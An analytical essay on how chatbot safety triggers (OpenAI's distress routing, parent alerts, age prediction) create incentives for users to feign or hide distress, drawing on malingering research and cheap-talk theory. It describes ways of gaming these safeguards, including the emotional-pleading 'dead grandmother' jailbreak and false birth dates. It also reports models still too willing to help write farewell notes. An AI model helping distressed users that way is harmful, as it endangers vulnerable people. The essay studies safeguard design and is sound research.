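# Safety triggers that give users benefits, and how people game them

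## The problem: benefits tied to signs of danger

Some online services respond differently when a user's words suggest danger. A chatbot company may send a message about suicide to a stronger model, let the model spend longer on its reply, show a crisis number or bring in a human. A *safety trigger* is the rule or classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) that detects signs of risk and makes such a change. One such change is *safety routing*, in which the service sends the message or the whole conversation to a different model. The signs are mostly words, which anyone can type. Some users who aren't in danger therefore have a reason to type them if they value the response, and people in real danger have a reason to leave them out if they dislike it.

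### A proposal to escalate high-stakes conversations

In August 2025 jimrandomh, a developer of the discussion forum LessWrong, proposed on the forum that free chatbots should be able to call on a smarter model when a conversation has high real-world stakes. His examples were users asking whether to go to the emergency room, having a break from reality, or drafting real legislation. The model itself would make the switch through a tool call, a command it can issue to other software. The instruction to do so would be in the system prompt, the text that a company places before every conversation. He had asked GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet whether their prompts contained anything like this, and both answered no, though a commenter doubted that models can reliably describe their own routing. OpenAI's router already chose between models for GPT-5 users, but it seemed to him to choose based on the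 difficulty of questions and the cost of answering them.

Besides the immediate benefit to those users, he had two broader reasons. He argued that a small, detectable share of conversations accounts for most of current models' effect on the world, and that AI companies should think hard about those conversations. He also saw the system prompt as part of how a company chooses the character its model will play. Instructions to be careful around medical topics fit a character whose job is to spare the company embarrassment and lawsuits, while an instruction to think longer when the user's situation is serious fits one he considered much less fake.

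An escalation was worth having at the time. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, complained in a remark reposted by Willison (2025) that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst. In the ranking he cited, GPT-5 came first at its highest effort setting but below the older GPT-4.1 at its minimal setting. Willison also reposted a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the share of free users who used a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before it answers) on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%. Even after that rise, most free users had something to gain from an escalation on most days.

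A commenter soon asked what would stop a user from tricking the model into seeing higher stakes than there were. jimrandomh replied that inventing a high-stakes situation would probably spoil the model's answer, because the invention would get mixed up with what the user really wanted it to think about. A reasonable rate limit on escalations would also keep the extra cost small, jimrandomh argued, since genuine cases are rare.

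The claim about spoiled answers holds only for some requests. Someone who wants help with a chess problem and pretends to have chest pains will get advice about chest pains. But another commenter pointed out that the stakes can be real and related to the task. For example, a user might ask for a job application to be written and add that he will kill himself if it fails. The threat may even be true, and it raises the stakes of getting the application right without changing the task. Users can add a sentence like this to almost any request, so the distortion that jimrandomh relied on would protect only against clumsy lies.

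The rate limit caps the bill but doesn't address another objection in the same thread, that routinely faking poor mental health to a chatbot is itself bad for the user's mental health and might lead to real problems. Detecting false threats would not be enough either, because people who sell prompting advice could keep recommending them. This harm depends on what users believe about the trigger, whether or not they are right.

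Research on feigned illness gives some support to this worry. The 2017 paper *Moral Reminders Do Not Reduce Symptom Over-Reporting Tendencies* describes how it could happen. People like to think of themselves as honest, and exaggerating their symptoms conflicts with that self-image. Some resolve the conflict by deciding that the symptoms are real, and the paper cites clinical cases and empirical data that point this way. This research did not study people typing a line into a chatbot to get a better cover letter, so applying it to them is a guess, though not an unreasonable one.

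One participant was less worried. They said emotional pleading was already a familiar jailbreak, a trick for getting a model past its restrictions. A user might claim, for example, that their dead grandmother wanted nothing more than to see a CAPTCHA solved. Yet few people seemed to have put such stories into their standing instructions. The participant also argued that someone who needs one better answer and doesn't want a subscription can buy a dollar of credit from a site that resells access to strong models, which is less trouble than lying. Someone replied that only highly technical users would think of this, and that many people who are good with words would rather lie.

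A dollar buys a few answers from a good model, so nobody gains more by lying to get them than that dollar and the trouble of paying it. But a lie takes only one sentence, which for many people is still easier than paying. The limit on what they gain also applies only to benefits that are for sale, and a dollar doesn't buy a trained counsellor's attention at three in the morning.

### Gaming, feigning, malingering and hiding

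*Gaming* means changing what one says or does to get a better result from a rule. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) reserve the word for moves that are neither dishonest nor against the rules. They cite a finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school admitted pupils based on the number of books at home, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads, and the number would stop predicting how well children do. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. For safety triggers, the word also has to cover lies, because people game them mostly through what they say.

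Hardt and colleagues do not think keeping the rule secret is a robust defence. Details leak, and outsiders can often work out a rule by watching whom it accepts. A chatbot user can test the rule alone, in an evening, by rephrasing a request until the answers improve.

*Feigning* is inventing or exaggerating symptoms or danger, whatever the motive. *Malingering* is the clinical term for feigning to obtain an external gain such as shelter, drugs, money or a way out of jail. People with factitious disorder feign just as deliberately, but for no clear external reward. Hopkins Guides' *Factitious Disorder* lists possible motives, including the attention and affection that come with being ill, coping with stress, and the enjoyment of stumping doctors. Psychiatrists class factitious disorder, but not malingering, as a mental disorder.

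Telling factitious disorder from malingering requires finding out why someone feigns symptoms. *Differentiating Factitious from Malingered Symptomatology* (van Impelen, Merckelbach and colleagues, 2017) notes that standard validity tests check whether reported symptoms are credible but give no information about motive. The paper describes an interview with extra questions about the wish to be a patient, such as whether the person would take medication with serious side effects. The interview separated students acting out factitious disorder from students acting out malingering better than an established test did, but the paper concludes that it is not ready for clinical use. A safety trigger has far less information than an interviewer. It may also give both kinds of reward at once, because a more careful and attentive reply is a better product and, for a lonely person, a form of attention.

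How much of the story is false matters too. *Malingering of Psychotic Symptoms in Psychiatric Settings* (Bellman, Chinthalapally and colleagues, 2022) describes three types of malingering defined by the psychiatrist Phillip Resnick. In *pure malingering*, the person makes the symptoms up. In *partial malingering*, the person exaggerates real symptoms. In *false imputation*, the person knowingly attributes real symptoms to the wrong cause. One of the patients described, a 37-year-old woman applying for disability benefits, presented four years of paranoia as schizophrenia, though all of it had occurred during daily methamphetamine use. Nobody has systematically measured how common each type is, but Bellman and colleagues report a clinical opinion that partial malingering is more common and pure malingering is quite rare.

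If that opinion carries over to chatbots, the typical person who games a safety trigger would be someone who describes a bad week as a crisis. Another Bellman patient shows how poorly the word "faker" can fit. He was 19 and came to an emergency department from jail after trying to hang himself. He reported hearing threatening voices. His symptoms grew dramatically worse in front of a new medical team and disappeared during leisure activities, and the doctors concluded that he wanted to be in a psychiatric ward instead of a cell. They had good reason to doubt the voices, but that didn't establish how safe he was.

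*Hiding*, the reverse of feigning, means playing down real symptoms or danger to avoid an unwanted response. Clinicians call it dissimulation, though some use that word for distortion in either direction. People hide symptoms to get a job, to leave a hospital or prison, or to keep custody of a child. Bellman and colleagues describe a 34-year-old man whom police brought in after what prosecutors said was an attempt to kill his wife and a friend. He was polite and calm and denied any mental illness, but earlier records showed schizoaffective disorder and several admissions. He hid his illness because he saw the hospital's response as a punishment. He repeatedly told the nurses that being seen as crazy and put in an institution was the worst thing he could imagine.

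Feigning and hiding both depend on incentives rather than on a fixed trait of certain people. Bellman and colleagues cite a study of the justice system that found feigned psychotic symptoms in 17.5% of defendants who hoped to be declared unfit for trial and in 64.5% of those who wanted psychiatric services instead of prison time. In emergency rooms, where the rewards are different, one reported rate of feigned psychiatric symptoms is 13%. A rate from one setting is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another, including the new setting a company creates when it attaches a benefit to a trigger.

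### Two errors, and why they pull against each other

A safety trigger can err by giving benefits to someone who is faking or by missing a real case. Statisticians measure how well a test avoids these errors by its *sensitivity*, the share of true cases it catches, and its *specificity*, the share of non-cases it correctly clears. The number of each kind of error also depends on the *base rate*, the share of the population that truly has the condition.

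When the evidence is fixed, the choice left to the designer is where to set the bar, and moving it trades one error for the other. Gaming makes the trade worse. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, prove a version of this. In their model an institution publishes a rule, and each person has features x that imply some likelihood of truly qualifying. A person can alter x to x′ at a cost c(x, x′) and does so whenever acceptance, which is worth 1, repays the cost. Looking more qualified costs more the further one has to climb, and looking less qualified is free. Under these assumptions every rule comes down to a threshold on the likelihood. The *social burden* of a rule f is the average cost that people who really do qualify (y = 1) would have to pay to get in:

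B₊(f) = E[ min c(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) = 1, given y = 1 ]

Raising the threshold can never lower this burden. If nobody gamed the rule, the most accurate threshold would be 0.5. When people do game it, a higher threshold may be more accurate, but any threshold that is more accurate than 0.5 also increases the burden on those who qualify.

Suppose the better response from a safety trigger is worth 1 to every user, and raising one's apparent likelihood of being in danger by 0.1 takes effort and discomfort equivalent to losing 0.5. Users will then exaggerate by up to 0.2. With the threshold at 0.5, everyone whose plain words rate at least 0.3 gets the response, including many who are probably fine. The company raises the threshold to 0.7, which excludes everyone below 0.5. But now a person in real danger whose plain words rate 0.6 has to exaggerate, losing 0.5 in effort and discomfort,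 to get a response that previously required no exaggeration. Another person in real danger, at 0.45, could previously get the response by exaggerating a little, but now goes without because the effort and discomfort would come to 1.25, more than the response is worth.

Strict rules can teach people with genuine needs to embellish. Clinicians describe a similar pattern, "iatrogenic malingering" (iatrogenic means caused by treatment), in which patients embellish or feign suicidal thoughts or hearing voices to get access to more comprehensive care. Milli and colleagues also find that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap grows as the institution makes its rule more robust. With safety triggers, the losers are likely to be people who describe their distress flatly or in a second language.

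Their measure of accuracy treats both errors as equally bad, which few people would accept where suicide is concerned. If failing a real case does harm M and serving a faker does harm F, it makes sense to respond whenever the probability of danger exceeds F/(F + M). When a miss is 99 times as bad as a wasted response, that threshold is 1%. A threshold that low means nearly everyone in trouble can get help without exaggerating, but it also makes faking almost effortless. Whether this is tolerable depends on F, which is small if a response uses a few cents of computing and larger if it takes an hour of a counsellor's time that someone else was waiting for.

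Milli and colleagues assume that everybody wants to be accepted, and that looking less qualified takes no effort. But when users dislike the safety response, people in danger want to look less at risk, and they can do so by staying silent. Lowering the threshold for the response may then cause it to miss real cases, if users learn that even a mild remark about feeling low sets off something they do not want.

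Better evidence can reduce both errors at once, but human judgment is less reliable than most people suppose. Drob, Meehan and Waxman (2009), in *Clinical and Conceptual Problems in the Attribution of Malingering in Forensic Evaluations*, cite a meta-analysis in which psychologists spotted lies in artificial tests with 62% accuracy, against 54% for students. They also describe a patient whom clinicians labelled an outright malingerer for faking amnesia. Records from an earlier hospital stay then showed a history of paranoia, and he had been refusing to tell the doctors anything because he took them for government spies. Drob and colleagues stress that feigning and real illness often occur together, and that an accusation can itself do harm. People with factitious disorder tend to be highly sensitive to rejection, and confronting them may raise the risk that they harm themselves.

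The evidence on the size of these problems and what reduces them comes from economic theory, experiments, hospital records, surveys, services that ration help by need, and chatbots that already route conversations based on signs of risk. Most of it comes from outside AI, because chatbots have had safety routing for little more than a year, while hospitals, courts and welfare offices have tied benefits to signs of distress for generations.

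## How chatbots route conversations that show signs of risk

In September 2025, a few weeks after jimrandomh's forum post, OpenAI announced a plan close to what he had asked for. It would also use GPT-5's existing router for conversations that show signs of distress. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes a fast model that answers most questions, a slower reasoning model called GPT-5 Thinking, and a router that chooses between them in real time.

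### From a reasoning model to a retrained fast one

In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those in which its system detects signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and had been harder to manipulate with adversarial prompts.

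By the end of the month, users had noticed replies from a model they hadn't chosen. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained in a statement that Willison (2025) reposted that OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the system could switch temporarily to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care. It routed each message separately, so a user could get one reply from the substitute and the next from the usual model. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

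Turley's description was much broader than the one from 2 September, because few conversations show acute distress but almost any personal conversation touches on an emotional topic.

The routing changed again within days. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, on 3 October the company updated GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, to recognise distress better, calm conversations down and point people to crisis services. OpenAI judged that Instant now handled messages showing distress as well as Thinking did. To help users more quickly, the company began sending these messages to Instant if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or Auto, the setting that lets the router choose the model.

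The published scores support part of that judgment. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares Instant before and after the update on deliberately hard test conversations, using language models as graders. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 93% where users showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 87% to 93% where they expressed an intention to harm themselves. The comparison includes no scores for Thinking, so readers cannot use it to check OpenAI's claim that the two models were equal.

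### What a faker could gain

The October change removed most of the reward for faking. The *gaming rent* is how much better off a person is, on balance, from faking a signal than from taking the best honest alternative. For free users in August 2025, the honest alternative was poor. BGR's *GPT-5 Is Available For Free To All ChatGPT Accounts* (2025) reports that they got ten GPT-5 messages every five hours, after which a smaller model took over, and one GPT-5 Thinking message a day.

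Suppose a free user in late September 2025 had a hard question. He valued an answer from Thinking at 10 and one from the fast model at 6, and the effort of faking distress took 1 off whatever he got. While he still had his daily Thinking message, he had no reason to lie, because he could get the 10 honestly. Once he had used it, asking honestly got him 6 and a successful lie got him 9, so the gaming rent was 3. After 3 October, the same lie got him the fast model, Instant, which left him with 5, or 1 less than asking honestly. If the question was hard enough for the router to send to Thinking anyway, presenting it as a crisis might send it to Instant instead, leaving him with 5 when he could have had 10.

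The example assumes that the invented crisis didn't spoil the answer, and that a switch caused by distress didn't use up his daily allowance. PYMNTS's *5 Ways OpenAI’s GPT-5 Is Supercharging ChatGPT for Users* reports that subscribers to Plus, a paid plan, could choose Thinking for 200 messages a week, and that switches ChatGPT made by itself didn't count towards that limit. A subscriber who had reached the limit therefore also had something to gain from triggering a switch.

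The opportunity lasted at most a month, from the announcement to the October update, and perhaps only about a week. A more limited one may have remained for free users who had used up their ten GPT-5 messages. They were talking to the smaller model, so being sent to Instant would have been an upgrade if safety routing overrode the limit. OpenAI's note on the change doesn't cover that case.

Later changes further reduced what users could gain by gaming the trigger. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of the free plan and of Go, its cheapest subscription, to reasoning. They now got the fast model by default and had to select Thinking themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* puts the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions.

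In August 2026, OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chats and a button for longer reasoning, according to its *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) confirms that text questions using the button have no separate limit. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* still describes everyday text messages as unlimited, subject to safeguards against abuse. The button gives free users an easier way to get longer reasoning than pretending to be in crisis.

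Free users still can't use the larger models, Terra and Sol, which require a subscription or payment by use. Their button runs Luna, the smallest model in the family. If OpenAI sent people in distress to Sol, free users would again have an incentive to appear distressed, as they did in September 2025. None of the distress responses OpenAI has described since October 2025 sends people to Sol.

When OpenAI began testing ads on its free and Go plans in February 2026, it kept them out of chats about sensitive topics, including mental health. Someone who talks about feeling low therefore sees fewer ads, but this benefit is too small to give people much reason to lie about how they feel.

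### One user's record of what set off the router

Outsiders tried to work out what the router was responding to. In the most detailed attempt, *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, a user called Lex (2025) published a record of 48 exchanges with ChatGPT on 28 September. The data ChatGPT sent with each reply included the name of the model that had written it. For some replies this was "gpt-5-chat-safety", which OpenAI had not documented.

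Many of the messages that triggered the switch to the safety model showed no distress. Lex had given the chatbot a persona called Nexus, and the system switched models after a mildly affectionate remark to Nexus and after a question about whether Nexus and the underlying language model would see something differently. Lex also found that it treated two almost identical requests differently. "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with the chosen model, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. Lex concluded that the router was policing emotional relationships with the chatbot, and called the evidence irrefutable.

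The evidence is weaker than that. One person produced all 48 exchanges, in one style and with one persona, and a language model, DeepSeek V3.1, parsed and analysed the data. The second of the paired requests adds both praise and a name. The two requests also came at different points in a conversation, and OpenAI's router takes the conversation into account. Nobody sent each version repeatedly in fresh chats to see how often the router switched. It is still likely that the router sometimes fired on harmless affection, which fits Turley's broad wording better than the earlier talk of acute distress. The exchanges can't be used to estimate how often it did so for other people, or how often it missed someone in real trouble.

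The word "Chat" in the model's name suggests a fast conversational model. If most flagged messages went to that model in late September, people who faked distress to get GPT-5 Thinking may not have gotten it even before the October update.

### Why GPT-4o users wanted to avoid the switch

The people who complained already had enough computing power, and many had deliberately chosen GPT-4o, an older model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew its older models from ChatGPT. A day later, in a post that Willison saved, Altman promised that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. Turley opened his September statement by acknowledging strong reactions to how the new system affected 4o's responses.

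These users had selected a particular model, and often paid for it, but received replies from another one when they wrote about their feelings. That is when a person attached to a model's manner would mind the switch most. OpenAI had justified the system by citing acute distress, and Lex also objected that rerouting therefore implied a user might be in crisis, even if they had only said something friendly.

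Some of what users missed about GPT-4o may have been what OpenAI was trying to remove. GPT-4o had a history of flattery, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company withdrew one update to it in April 2025 because its answers had become too agreeable. In an example of the newer model's behaviour that OpenAI published in October 2025, a user says he prefers talking to AIs over real people. The model thanks him, says it is there to add to the good things people give him, not replace them, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. A clinician might approve of that reply, but someone who wanted the company of a familiar voice could easily take it as a rebuff.

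This gives users a reason to hide emotion, including real despair. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) reports that some people already avoid disclosing suicidal thoughts or calling a helpline because they fear being held in hospital against their will. It also cites an autobiographical essay by Django Ellenhorn, who told a chatbot that he wasn't suicidal when he was.

Being switched to a different model is a far milder consequence than being held in a locked ward, and it presumably stops fewer people from speaking openly. But the switch happens immediately, and regular users see it repeatedly. It is not known how many GPT-4o users held back because of it. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, so users there can no longer lose access to it by being switched.

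### How many users show signs of danger

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how common signs of risk are. The company also had clinicians compare the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations involving each kind of risk.

| Signs | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
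| Suicide | 0.15% | 0.05% | 52% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 39% |
| Strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 42% |

For suicide, the figure for users counts explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The categories overlap, so their figures can't be added together. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% comes to over a million people a week. The clinicians reached the same verdict on the quality of a reply in 71% to 77% of cases.

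Signs this rare are hard to detect without many false alarms, as OpenAI points out. If 500 of a million messages indicate suicidal thoughts, a classifier with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, which would be very good, catches 495 of them. It also flags about 10,000 of the other messages, so roughly 95% of its alarms are false even if nobody is faking. If every alarm brought a costly benefit, such as a counsellor's time, most of the money would be spent on people who had never asked for that benefit.

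The estimates count signs of risk in the text, without distinguishing real danger from pretence, fiction or classifier errors. Unless OpenAI's system missed a great many cases, users who feigned explicit suicidal planning in a given week cannot have been much more than 0.15% of all users, because that figure already includes them. But even if all those signs were genuine and only another 0.15% of users started faking them, half of the resulting signs would be false. A company that attached a valuable benefit to the trigger could reach that point even if most of its users never considered lying.

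### Notes that carry over between conversations

A system that judges messages one at a time misses danger that builds up slowly. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced safety summaries to deal with this. When a conversation contains signs of suicide, self-harm or violence towards others, a model trained for safety reasoning can write a short factual note about it, which is kept for a limited time. ChatGPT uses the note only when a later conversation raises a serious safety concern, and may then calm things down, withhold dangerous details or suggest something safer. This approach gives the model more information instead of sending the user to a different model.

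OpenAI ran its own tests of the new training and the notes on simulated high-risk conversations. Within a single long conversation, safe responses increased by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. When the signs of risk were spread over several conversations, the increases on GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. OpenAI did not publish the starting scores, so a 50% increase could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. Over more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some of them contain errors. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes.

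Notes like these make faking riskier. If someone invents a crisis, ChatGPT may respond cautiously to their innocent question about medicines days later. The notes also make it harder to hide danger by splitting it across separate chats. But users who know about the notes have more to lose from an honest remark, since it can affect later conversations. OpenAI's tests measured how the model responded to signs of risk that simulated users had already given, so they could not show whether real users would give fewer signs because of the notes.

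### Alerts to parents and guesses about age

OpenAI may notify a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's if its system and trained reviewers find signs of serious danger. Few other chatbot triggers involve another person, and many teenagers would do a lot to avoid this one.

In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported that the alerts to parents often didn't arrive. The institute, which is partly funded by the AI industry, belongs to Common Sense Media, an organisation that reviews media and technology for families. The institute's staff ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a teen mode in August. Testers talked explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent received an alert.

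*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) gives more detail about the same tests. A tester posing as a 13-year-old talked about self-harm for 15 minutes without setting off an alert. A 30-minute conversation that included a stated plan to die also set off no alert, nor did others that lasted an hour.

Alerts did arrive for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The institute infers that the system responds more to accumulated history than to the severity of what a teenager writes. If so, the alerts are hard to trigger with a single lie, but they would also miss a teenager in crisis who opens a new account. Weeks of lying can still trigger them, since the testers were themselves pretending and their older accounts produced alerts.

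The institute also found failures in ordinary replies. After teen mode launched, ChatGPT left out more than one in four of the crisis referrals that testers thought a conversation needed.

Age prediction is another trigger that many people would like to avoid. Since January 2026, OpenAI has used a model to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18, based on the account's age, the times of day the person is active, patterns of use and the person's stated age. Accounts classed as under 18 get a more restricted ChatGPT, with less graphic content and no romantic or violent roleplay. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (October 2025) had already set the rule that users whose age is in doubt should be treated as minors. Adults who are misclassified can prove their age with a selfie.

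Here adults and many teenagers both want to look like adults, so both have a reason to push the age estimate upwards. Habits are harder to disguise than a sentence, which ought to make the estimate harder to game. But in the institute's tests, which ran over many days, accounts registered as adults' never moved to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. A false birth date at registration was enough to keep these accounts out of the teen version.

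### What Claude and Gemini do

Other companies respond differently to the same signs. Saltz and Leibowicz compared the leading chatbots as of February 2026. When Anthropic's classifier detected signs of suicide or self-harm in a conversation with Claude, the user saw a banner with crisis resources. When a message to Gemini looked very likely to concern self-harm, Google's system redirected the user to crisis resources instead of continuing the conversation. ChatGPT was more likely to continue the conversation, and offered hotline numbers and grounding exercises, which aim to ease panic by directing attention to one's surroundings. As far as Saltz and Leibowicz knew, no company was passing self-harm cases to the police or connecting users directly to a human helper.

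These choices create different incentives. A banner gives fakers nothing they couldn't find with a search engine, and people in danger can read it and keep talking. Ending the conversation is just as useless to fakers, but it takes away what the user came for, so it gives people in real trouble a reason to avoid wording that would trigger it. Saltz and Leibowicz make the related clinical point that ending a conversation and displaying a number is not necessarily adequate support.

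More recent tests suggest that models have improved but still overlook indirect signs of risk. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Fried and Mills (2026) report in *AI safety gaps* that leading models were less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. Most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress was apparent. This weakness has little effect on people who fake being at risk, because they can state the danger outright, but it matters more for people in trouble who ask only for help with a letter.

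## Theory: when a claim that costs nothing can be believed

Whether a company can believe a user who claims to be in danger depends on what both endangered and safe users want from the response. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly in job applicants and sellers, and much of their theory applies to safety triggers with few changes.

### Two types of user and one inequality

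Suppose some users are in need (N) and the rest would be faking if they said so (F). Compared with the ordinary service, the response is worth v(N) to a person in need and v(F) to a person who isn't. Making the claim costs c, which includes effort, embarrassment and guilt. People make the claim if the response is worth more to them than c, and tell the truth if the two are equal. Users then sort themselves honestly when

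v(F) ≤ c ≤ v(N)

The left half keeps people who aren't in need from claiming, and the right half means that people in need still do.

Suppose a claim gets the user a better model, which is worth 8 to someone in crisis and 3 to someone with a hard homework question. With c = 0, both make the claim. If one user in a hundred is in crisis, one claim in a hundred is genuine. The company already knew that rate, so it learns nothing from the claims. With a cost between 3 and 8, only people in crisis would make the claim, but they would have to bear that cost, which would leave them with at most 5 of the 8.

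Now suppose the response is a slower conversation that keeps returning to how the user feels and whether they are safe. It is worth 5 to a person in need and −2 to someone who wants their code fixed. The inequality holds with c = 0, so the company can believe the claim without checking it.

Finally, suppose the trigger ends the conversation and alerts a relative. A person in need values this outcome at −4 and other users value it at −1, so nobody makes the claim. No value of c can fix this, because c would have to be both at least −1 and at most −4. If some users who aren't in need enjoy the attention and value the outcome at 2, they are the only people who set off the trigger on purpose.

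A person in need can't always avoid this response by making no claim, because ordinary conversation can also set off the trigger. They have to hide their need, which means watching their words and getting advice that ignores their main problem. If h measures how bad hiding is for them and v(N) = −4, they hide whenever h is below 4. The company would hardly want to make hiding more painful, so it has to make the response less unwelcome.

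Real users of each type vary in how much they value a better model. If some fakers value it more than some people in crisis do, every level of c lets in fakers or turns away people in need, and most levels do both.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and nobody can verify it. Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) uses the example of Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer that doesn't. If her ability is high, a demanding job is worth 2 to her and an easy one 0. If her ability is low, the demanding job is worth 0 and the easy one 1. The employer also wants the job to match her ability, so she has no reason to lie and it has no reason to doubt her. But if the demanding job is better paid and worth 2 to her whatever her ability, she will claim high ability even when hers is low, and the employer will learn nothing from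 her claim.

In a cheap-talk equilibrium, the listener responds to each message m with a(m). Each type of speaker sends the message that brings the response it likes best, and a(m) is the listener's best response given which types send m. There is always an equilibrium in which the speaker babbles and the listener ignores every message. Farrell and Rabin call it absurd when both sides would gain from the truth, but if every type wants the same response, no better equilibrium exists.

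Many situations fall in between, where users want a little more than their situation calls for. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that messages can then reveal a range but not an exact value. Suppose severity t is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The company wants to respond with strength t, and the user wants t + 0.1. If the company took the severity users state at face value, everyone would add 0.1, and if it subtracted 0.1 to compensate, everyone would add 0.2.

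Two broad categories solve the problem. Users below 0.3 say "mild", users above say "serious", and the company responds with the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A user at exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. Users below 0.3 do better by saying "mild" and users above do better by saying "serious", so nobody gains by lying. Three categories would fail in this example. If users wanted 0.25 more than their situation called for, even two would fail.

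A trigger with two or three broad levels may therefore get more honest reports than one with a ten-point scale. This works only if users would find an extreme response too much. People who want the strongest model whatever their problem have the same incentive to exaggerate as Sally does when the demanding job pays better.

Round asking prices in online bargaining show how a free message can sort people. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, analysed millions of online bargaining interactions. Items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. Any seller can list at a round number, but only those in a hurry want to trade a lower price for a quicker sale.

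### Costly signals

A claim can also be believable because it is harder for some people to make. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the classic example, education. Suppose employers pay 2 to people they think are productive and 1 to everyone else. A year of study costs a productive person 0.5 and an unproductive person 1. If employers require study for the higher pay, which is worth an extra 1, unproductive people won't enrol when the requirement is at least one year, and productive people will enrol as long as it is at most two. Any requirement between one and two years therefore separates the two groups, even if the courses teach nothing useful.

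The general condition for honest sorting is that each extra unit of the signal costs less for the people the listener wants to reward. In the model with two types of user, the cost c then depends on the type, and honest sorting requires v(F) ≤ c(F) and c(N) ≤ v(N). The claim can then separate the two types even if they value the response equally.

A single typed sentence doesn't meet this condition well. It takes everyone about the same effort, and shame or exhaustion may make it harder for the person in danger, when it should be easier for them. Inventing a long, detailed account used to take some skill, but a chatbot can now write one. A history of conversations comes closer to meeting Spence's condition. Someone who has been in distress for weeks would have written those messages anyway, while a faker has to write them to get the benefit. ChatGPT's alerts to parents, which seem to depend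 on accumulated history, may work partly like this.

Lying may also carry a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. Kartik (2008) models this in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* by subtracting k·C(claimed type, true type) from the speaker's payoff. When k = 0, the model reduces to cheap talk. When k is very high, people come close to telling the truth. At values in between, nearly everyone exaggerates, and listeners allow for it. The situation of a person who tells the plain truth then seems less serious than it is, so even people who only want to be understood correctly have to exaggerate.

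In Kartik's equilibria, listeners can tell the milder types apart by how much they claim, but the highest types all use the strongest available messages. If users exaggerate their distress in this way, a trigger will be least accurate at ranking the most severe cases, which are the ones a company with few counsellors most needs to rank.

These models may overstate how much people lie. Farrell and Rabin remark that people lie less than game theory predicts, and Kartik cites experiments that suggest people are averse to lying. For users with this aversion, c is above zero even when a claim takes no effort. They may not feel it as strongly towards a chatbot, however.

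### The revelation principle

The revelation principle, a standard theorem about designing rules for people with private information, limits how far cleverer questions can get around these problems. For any rule that people game, another rule can achieve the same results while everyone tells the truth. Suppose users with mild problems have learned to call them severe, and users with severe problems call them unbearable. The company could respond to "mild" as it now responds to "severe", and to "severe" as it now responds to "unbearable". Everyone would get the same response as before, and nobody would have a reason to exaggerate.

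Formally, let s(t) be the message that type t sends under the old rule and g(m) the response to message m. The new rule asks people for their type and gives them f(t) = g(s(t)). If type t could gain by reporting t′, it could also have gained by sending s(t′) under the old rule, and then s(t) would not have been its best choice. The designer therefore needs to consider only rules for which

u(f(t), t) ≥ u(f(t′), t) for all t and t′

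where u(r, t) is what response r is worth to type t. Economists call such a rule *incentive-compatible*, meaning that no one gains by misreporting.

Suppose a trigger uses only the user's text, and its sole reward is a better model that both types want. For both types to tell the truth, neither can gain by giving the other's report, so both must get the same response. Even a subtle questionnaire can't change that. Giving some reports a better chance of the better model doesn't help either, because everyone would choose the report with the best odds. To tell the types apart, the company has to change the response, make false claims harder or riskier, or use evidence other than the user's words.

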